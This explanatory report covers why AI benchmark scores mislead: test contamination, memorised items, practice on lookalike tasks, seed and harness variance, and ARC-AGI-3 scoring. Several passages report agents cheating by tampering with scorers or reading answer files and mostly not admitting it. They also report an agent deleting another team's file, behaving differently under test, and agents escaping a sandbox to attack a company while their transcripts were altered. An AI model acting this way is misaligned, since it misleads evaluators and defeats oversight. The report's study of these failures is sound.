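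The new problems seemed no harder than the GSM8K problems. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had some real ability. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

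Another check is to reword or alter existing items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a test of this kind, MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. A drop also doesn't show whether a model had seen the original tasks or had only practised on similar ones.

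An evaluator can also use dates, either by comparing a model's results on items published before and after its training data ends, or by comparing models with different cut-off dates on the same items. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses the second approach as an extra check on questions whose creators had kept them off the public web until release. The weakness of that approach is that models with later cut-offs are usually more capable anyway. The first approach avoids this problem but works only if the newer items are no harder than the older ones.

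The most direct evidence is a model reproducing test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four *base models*, which have been through pretraining but no later training. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Another item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. After solving one HumanEval programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example".

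The last column of the table shows each model's average over 20 benchmarks if every leaked item counts as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked items are marked wrong. This is strong evidence that test items were in its training data, but the adjusted scores understate its ability, because a model may be able to solve an item it has also memorised. On GSM8K, 80.1% of the items leaked, and marking them wrong lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. That 17.2% comes from the other 19.9% of the items, so ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly, only slightly below its rate of about 92% on the leaked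 items. But this gap may understate the effect of contamination, since ERNIE may have trained on items that it did not write out in full.

Trained models can also reproduce test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task from a prompt that contained little more than the task's ID.

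GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of the software. Such recall could help explain how Claude Mythos 5 passed most of the benchmark's flawed tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

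### Having practised on near copies

Training data can contain the equivalent of a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, requires a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a program that does the same job by a different method.

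The researchers found at least one near copy in Olmo 3's training data of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. They searched all of the later training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true figure for CodeForces is probably higher. Developers' usual filters mainly detect matching text. Together, all the filters the researchers tried would have removed 11% of the near copies for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

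They then split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half and tested it on both halves. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Training material | Half with copies in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact or near copies | about +20 | about +20 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
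| MBPP | Exact copies | +17 | +9 |
| MBPP | Near copies | +2 | +7 |

Most scores on related benchmarks did not rise, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to each test. The evidence for MuSR is weaker than it looks because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to show an improvement.

Even a small share of near copies of test items in the training data can raise a model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are near copies. Training on near copies of half of MuSR at that rate raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points.

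Developers can also produce lookalike tasks in bulk. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues that this has happened, intentionally or not, with its older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation uses private tasks for official scores so that models cannot memorise the answers.

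Language models receive the grids as numbers. In the benchmark's colour code, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor this code, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". The foundation concludes that ARC data is well represented in the underlying model. This doesn't show how much that exposure contributed to the model's score, because public ARC tasks are on the web and a model could have learned the colour code without practising on large numbers of similar tasks.

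The foundation describes a simple way to generate that practice:

1. A model invents new tasks in the style of the benchmark.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. They repeat the process, potentially with millions of tasks.

Some competitors have openly trained on generated tasks. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2, by combining generated training data with further training during the test.

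A system can score well even on a private test set without having the ability, if the private tasks are of the same kind as the public ones. Suppose every task combines two of 200 possible rules, such as reflecting a shape and filling its holes. There are 19,900 such pairs. A developer who generates a million random tasks will cover each pair about 50 times, including the pairs used in the private set, without seeing a private task.

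A model trained this way has a real skill, but a narrower one than the benchmark is meant to measure. ARC-AGI is meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, and heavy practice makes its tasks familiar. The new levels in Procgen have the same limitation, since the same generator produced the training levels. To keep ARC-AGI's tasks unfamiliar, the foundation wants private tasks to differ in kind from any public examples, and it required each environment in ARC-AGI-3 to be unlike the earlier ones.

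### Satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task

A system can also exploit the way a test awards points. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei describe an RL agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress towards the finish.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

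DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to intermediate rewards, which developers add to make a task easier to learn but which can change the best strategy. Suppose that finishing the course takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while circling earns 30 points every three seconds. Circling then earns 1,200 points in the same two minutes, so an agent that maximises its score will circle. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, where the score was misleading because it didn't show whether the agent could finish a race.

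Other agents have exploited the test environment, for example by replaying memorised moves in Atari games or sliding along walls in a navigation simulator.

Language models that work as agents have more ways to score well without having the ability, because they can often read files, run programs and search the web. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model attempts 25 scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

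OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the models with the lowest rates mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is far larger than that interval.

The rates do not show how much cheating has inflated scores on other benchmarks. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

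*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect on scores more directly by testing 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Cheating was involved in 37.1% of the passes, and removing those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Some models searched the web for published solutions, and others read the flag from the files used to run the test.

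Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had found much less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST reported cheating in 0.3% of logs. That is a share of all logs, so it is not directly comparable with the 37.1%, which is a share of passes.

Other evaluators have also found that cheating is common. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated on some of them. Most did not admit it when asked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. These instructions may have encouraged cheating, but many automatically marked benchmarks apply much the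 same rule.

### Declared and undeclared practice

RL agents usually train in the environment they are tested in, and researchers report how much training they had, so readers can allow for it. Training a language model on test items makes its score misleading, because readers take the score as evidence of what the model can do without having seen them. Such training is usually undeclared and hard to verify. When a model's training data is private, the truthful answer to whether it included test items is often "unknown", according to Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) in *Benchmark Contamination*. They propose a standard form for reporting contamination that allows this answer. None of the 41 documents they audited covered all five types of contamination they distinguish.

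Contamination can also happen by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on that benchmark and have since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the contamination only because the training data was public.

### How well do the remedies work?

Keeping test items private keeps them out of the training data, but Angulo and colleagues point out that it does not address the other types of contamination. For example, a private medical test based on published case reports may contain questions that a model can answer by recalling the reports. Items are also no longer completely private once evaluators send them to a developer's servers to test a model. Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk with GSM1k but held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

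Keeping test questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Auditors could correct many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

New test items are a good defence against memorised answers, but only until models have been trained on them. They can also be so similar to older items that practising on the older ones is enough to score well. On SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone doesn't show how much came from better programming and how much from familiarity with the tasks.

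Evaluators can generate large numbers of new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests this approach by hiding part of an item and asking a model to fill it in. Three leading models correctly guessed the missing parts much less often for newly generated items than for existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had memorised less of the new items. This check does not detect whether a model has practised the same type of task, and developers can generate training tasks as easily as evaluators can generate test items. A generator that only changes the numbers in a problem also covers very little of the skill.

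Reviewing transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, can catch an agent looking up an answer or tampering with the scorer. It is much less useful for detecting contamination in training, since a model can use a memorised answer without the transcript showing where it came from. Kouremetis' study audited each of its 1,518 transcripts, which would be a lot of work for a large benchmark. UK AISI instead uses a language model to review transcripts, and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

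Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating overall but does not eliminate it. In Kouremetis' study, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more than before.

Evaluators can also cut an agent off from the web and remove answers from its files. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test with deliberately relaxed safety settings escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI first reported that the agents had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring program. The agents' transcripts had been altered, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately.

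## How much of a score comes from chance and from the test set-up?

Even if a system hasn't memorised the answers or cheated, it may score differently on a second test. Part of the difference is chance, such as a lucky training run or an unusually easy set of questions. The rest comes from the set-up, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of harness. Either effect can be larger than the improvements that researchers report.

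### Repeating a training run

To measure how chance affects scores in RL, researchers repeat the whole training run with different *random seeds*, numbers that determine the network's starting values and the agent's random actions. These seeds don't change the task, unlike the seeds that generate levels in Procgen.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm and settings to train ten agents to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body, run. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If someone had labelled the groups "old method" and "new method", readers would have mistaken this difference for an improvement in the method.

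According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep RL papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more than five seeds. Some researchers also trained several agents and reported only the best.

Using the same random seed every time makes an experiment repeatable, but the result does not show how the algorithm would do with another seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely.

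### One hundred runs of Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much chance affects scores on Atari 100k, the test that limits practice to 100,000 actions per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. The researchers trained each of five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on all 26 games. To imitate smaller studies, they then drew random sets of three, five or ten runs and calculated the median score for each set.

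The medians varied so much that a few runs could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order. For example, OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. Researchers had often assumed that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but a stable median took 50 to 100.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with an imaginary algorithm whose scores were higher by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one.

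With few runs, the median can also be wrong on average. Suppose an agent always scores 0.9 in one game, and in each of two others scores 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. Its true average scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, so the true median is 0.2. But the median of a single run is the higher of the two uncertain scores, which is 0.3 three times in four and 0.1 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. For SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03 on average, more than a third of SPR's lead over a version of DrQ.

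A difference in scoring rules distorted the comparison between DER and CURL even more. DER's published score came from the end of training, while CURL's came from a rule similar to taking the best score reached at any point. Taking the best score inflates the result through chance. If repeated tests of an unchanging agent give scores from 0.2 to 0.4, the best of ten will usually be close to 0.4. CURL appeared to be better than DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published result. This is strong evidence that DER is the better algorithm.

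Few researchers can afford 100 runs. Training on more than 50 Atari games at the standard length, with five runs each, takes over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a confidence interval for whatever runs are available. Their method is the *stratified bootstrap*:

1. For each game, a program draws as many runs as the researchers have, at random, and may pick the same run more than once.
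2. It calculates the overall score from the drawn runs.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

These intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The researchers also applied similar methods to Procgen to estimate how likely a new algorithm was to beat an older one on a randomly chosen game. The probability was only 50% to 70% for several published improvements, and 40% to 50% for one.

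### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median. To calculate it, the evaluator pools the scores from all runs of all games and averages the middle half. With ten runs of each of 26 games, this means dropping the 65 lowest and 65 highest scores and averaging the other 130.

Take eight human-normalised scores: 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 12.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
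|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.3 / 8 | 1.79 |
| Median | (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 | 0.25 |
| Interquartile mean | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 4 | 0.35 |

The mean makes the agent look much better than the human reference, although the agent beat the reference only once. The median uses only the two middle scores, so it would stay the same if the score of 0.8 fell to 0.4, while the interquartile mean would fall to 0.25. The interquartile mean averages more scores than the median, so it varies less from one set of runs to the next.

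The interquartile mean also leaves out the worst results, so an agent can fail completely in a few games without affecting it. For readers who care about such failures, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, with scores above 1 counted as 1. The eight scores above have an optimality gap of 0.59, and the score of 12 does not offset the two zeros.

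### Which questions, and which answers?

A trained language model's score depends partly on chance, both in which questions the test includes and in how the model answers them. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently next time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's items as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar questions. If a model answers each item once and gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the *standard error* of its score is

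√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many items. On a test with only 66 tasks, such as version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a score of 64% has a margin of nearly 12 points.

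Asking a model each question several times reduces only the variation in its score that comes from randomness in its answers. Miller gives an example in which the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the selection of questions.

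Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable token. On a true/false test, a model that was right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another would then always get the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's example, the variance is then as large as with one random answer per question, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

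The formula gives too small a margin when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. For Anthropic models, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which means DROP was about as precise as a test with 1,000 unrelated questions. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and the same adjustment nearly doubled its standard error.

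Comparing two models item by item can make a test more precise. Suppose models A and B take the same 500-item test and score 80% and 77%. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a difference of 3 points, plus or minus 5.1, so B could easily be the better model. But suppose both models get 375 items right, A alone gets another 25, and B alone gets another 10. They then disagree on only 35 items, so the margin for this *paired comparison* falls to 2.3 points. The 3-point difference exceeds this margin, so we can conclude that A does better on questions of this kind.

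Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models.

### What if a developer trained the model again?

None of these margins includes the chance variation between training runs. RL researchers can measure this variation by training a small agent five or ten times, but training a leading language model costs so much that developers almost never repeat the whole process just for this purpose.

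Chance variation between training runs matters to a developer who wants to know whether new training data or a new training method caused an improvement, but not to someone choosing between two finished models, who will use the same models that were tested. If repeating the same training changed a model's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point gap could be luck even on a test with a million questions. Nobody knows the true figure for today's largest models, and results from smaller models may not apply to them.

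### Answering easy questions every time

An average can also hide inconsistent answers. Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues, has 544 easy items in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants might change the names or the layout of a picture but need the same skill. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

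The researchers gave each item to a model six times and used the answers to calculate the probability that the model would get a family of four items right on all 16 attempts, four for each item. If a model is right all six times on three of the items but only five times on the fourth, there is a one in three chance that four randomly chosen answers to the fourth item are all right, so the family's score is 33%, even though 23 of the model's 24 answers were correct.

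The five best models answered 96% to 98% of items correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 86% by the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew:

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models' errors were concentrated on particular items. If the errors had been spread randomly over all attempts, these models' average on the strict measure would have been only about 60%. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from items a model got wrong every time, and half from items it got right only sometimes.

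The strict scores do not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. There is also no comparable human score, because they did not test people on the variants. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person had only one attempt, and the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. People might therefore also fall well short of 100% on the strict measure.

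### Prompts and reasoning effort

Most benchmarks use only one wording for each question. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sadjoli and colleagues in which optimising the prompts changed which model ranked first on a leaderboard. The 2026 paper recommends rewording questions without changing the correct answers, and reporting the best and worst accuracy alongside the usual score.

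Humanity's First Exam shows how much a score can depend on which version of a question is used. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, the 18 models gave wrong answers in 78 of 108 attempts at one variant, but in only 11 of 324 attempts at the other three items. A benchmark with only that variant would have suggested that most models lacked the skill.

Many models also have a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. The table shows how it affected scores on the strict measure.

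| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% |

Gemini 4 Neon led at low reasoning effort and GPT-6.2 Astra at the highest. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

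Effort settings with the same name don't give different models the same reasoning budget. Gemini 4 Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens at low effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra used 204 at its highest setting. The companies count tokens differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large.

Tools can change what a test measures. Liu and Han (2026) first ran coding agents with web access in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those results and blocked the web.

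### How much does the harness matter?

Published scores for the same model can differ greatly between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-4o's scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness.

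A single run with each harness can't show whether a difference in scores comes from the harness or from chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on a set of 15 customer-service tasks, a difference of four tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% on one run and 87% on a repeat with nothing changed, a difference of two tasks.

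Liu and Han made this comparison on a larger scale, running seven models with three harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and repeating many of the runs unchanged. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model little more than a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and summarise the history when it gets too long. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models solved, with commas separating repeated runs.

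| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

In the first run with HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, but in the second run each of the three harnesses solved 24. Across the seven models, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as repeating a run with the same harness, while switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

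Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of the 12 pairwise comparisons between harnesses, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. A single run can still be misleading, even with this many tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points in the second run. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

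The harness did affect scores with some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. A likely cause is that OpenCode stops when a response reaches the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompts the model to continue. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way in OpenCode, 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

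The choice of harness often affects cost more than how many tasks are solved. For one model in Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern on 642 coding tasks, where the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one harness as with another.

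The harness mattered more in Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of five models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The researchers ran every combination three times and divided the variance in the scores among its possible sources. Averaged over four types of task, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Harness | 12% |
| Particular combinations of model and harness | 12% |
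| Differences between repeated runs | 18% |

These shares depend on which models and tasks are in the study. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and its combinations with particular models accounted for 40%. Including a very weak model would increase the share due to the choice of model without making the harness any less important for the other models.

Wang and colleagues found that scores differed between harnesses partly because the harness had a large effect on whether the model could finish. On two types of task, some harnesses ended without an answer much more often than others. On questions that the model answered with every harness, scores were usually within 6 points of each other. In a separate experiment with a limit on input length, they stopped a harness from summarising old history, and the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on browser tasks fell from 44% to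 5%, mostly because the history no longer fitted within the limit.

### Settings for reinforcement learning agents

An RL agent needs no prompt, but its algorithm has settings such as the size of the network and how fast it learns. Henderson and colleagues found that a larger network reduced PPO's average return on HalfCheetah from 2,201 to −1,180. PPO might still work with the larger network if other settings were changed too. A researcher who carefully tunes a new method and leaves an older one on unsuitable settings can therefore produce a large but misleading improvement.

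Scores can also depend on how an algorithm is coded. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO, another common algorithm, with the same main settings, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

The number of frames for which each action is repeated determines how often an agent can act. If the Atari emulator repeated each action for two frames instead of the usual four, the agent could react sooner, but 100,000 actions would cover half as much play. Two agents trained for the same number of actions under these different settings would have had different amounts of practice.

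An agent's score also depends on the format of its observations. Shrinking a game's screen image reduces computation but can erase a small bullet, while an agent given the bullet's coordinates doesn't have to find it in an image. In the simulated navigation tests by Gervet and colleagues, switching to the real robot's camera settings lowered the success rate by 6 points.

### Should every system get the same conditions?

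An evaluator can give all systems identical conditions or let each one use the conditions that suit it best. Identical conditions are better for finding out which model is stronger, because no model can score higher just because it had a better harness or more time spent adjusting its prompt. But a shared harness may still suit some models better than others, as the length limit in OpenCode did. Wang and colleagues compromised by giving every combination the same time limit and tasks but leaving most of each harness's own settings in place.

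Letting developers choose the test conditions better shows what a customer can get from a product, but it also rewards effort spent on the test itself. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Anthropic's and Google's scores for their own models tend to be 2 to 4 points higher than the best results with open harnesses, and attributes the difference to choices such as prompt design and extra computing. The higher score is more relevant for customers who will use the same set-up, but too optimistic for others.

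RL researchers face the same choice. Giving every algorithm the same settings may favour the one they were designed for, while letting researchers tune each algorithm as they like favours the algorithms that get more computing time. It is fairer to give each algorithm the same tuning budget and then fix its settings before testing it on other games, as Bellemare and colleagues did with Atari. Henderson and colleagues add that an older method should at least match its original published results before anyone claims to have beaten it.

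Evaluators can score a language model under common conditions and again under its developer's preferred conditions, and repeat both evaluations. This gets expensive, since even one full evaluation on HELM can cost thousands of dollars, according to Lanctot and colleagues. But without both scores, readers may mistake a better harness for a better model. The same problem arises when language models play games. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has separate results from two harnesses.

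## What do games show when language models play them?

When a language model plays a game, the environment determines whether a move is legal and whether the player has won, so the evaluator needs no answer key or judge. The same is true for an RL agent, but the two kinds of player receive different inputs and preparation.

An Atari agent receives the screen image and picks one of 18 actions. A language model usually receives a written description, a grid of numbers or an image, and its harness turns the text it writes into a move. The model can therefore also fail because of how its reply is formatted. In one of ARC Prize's sample agents for its games, a reply that isn't exactly the name of a valid action ends the game.

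The game also pauses while the language model writes its reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens before each move. An Atari emulator pauses for a reinforcement learning agent too, but the agent's network computes each action in one quick pass. The language model has much longer to work out each move, so tests like this measure planning much better than reflexes.

An RL agent has usually practised the game for somewhere between 100,000 actions and billions of frames. A language model normally starts without any practice episodes. Its parameters don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns has to fit in its prompt or its notes. But it may already know the game from its training data. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. Players have been publishing guides to that game since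 2004, so a model could win partly from memory.

### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how players cope with games they cannot have seen before. It has 135 environments, each a turn-based puzzle game with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

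*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation set up a small game studio to make the environments. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide. The games also had to differ from existing video games and from one another. To check for similarity between two games, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

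The designers want random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they accept lucky wins on the easy first level. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. Later levels are hard for an RL agent that explores at random, because it may never reach a win to learn from.

The environments form three sets:

| Set | Environments | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
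| Public | 25 | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing models that run on developers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | The annual ARC Prize competition |

The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, as a precaution against practice on lookalikes.

### How people did on the same games

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They received no instructions and had one attempt per game. They were asked to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed all its levels.

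The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments on that rule. The statement doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All 10 people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 12 solved sp80. Across the 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The rate for the private games is probably lower, because they are harder.

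### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete each level. For one level, the basic formula is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system took. The foundation modelled this on SPL, the navigation score that compares the shortest path with the path taken, but squared the ratio to penalise inefficient play more heavily. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions:

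| AI's actions | Score without squaring, as in SPL | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 80% | 64% |
| 40 | 50% | 25% |
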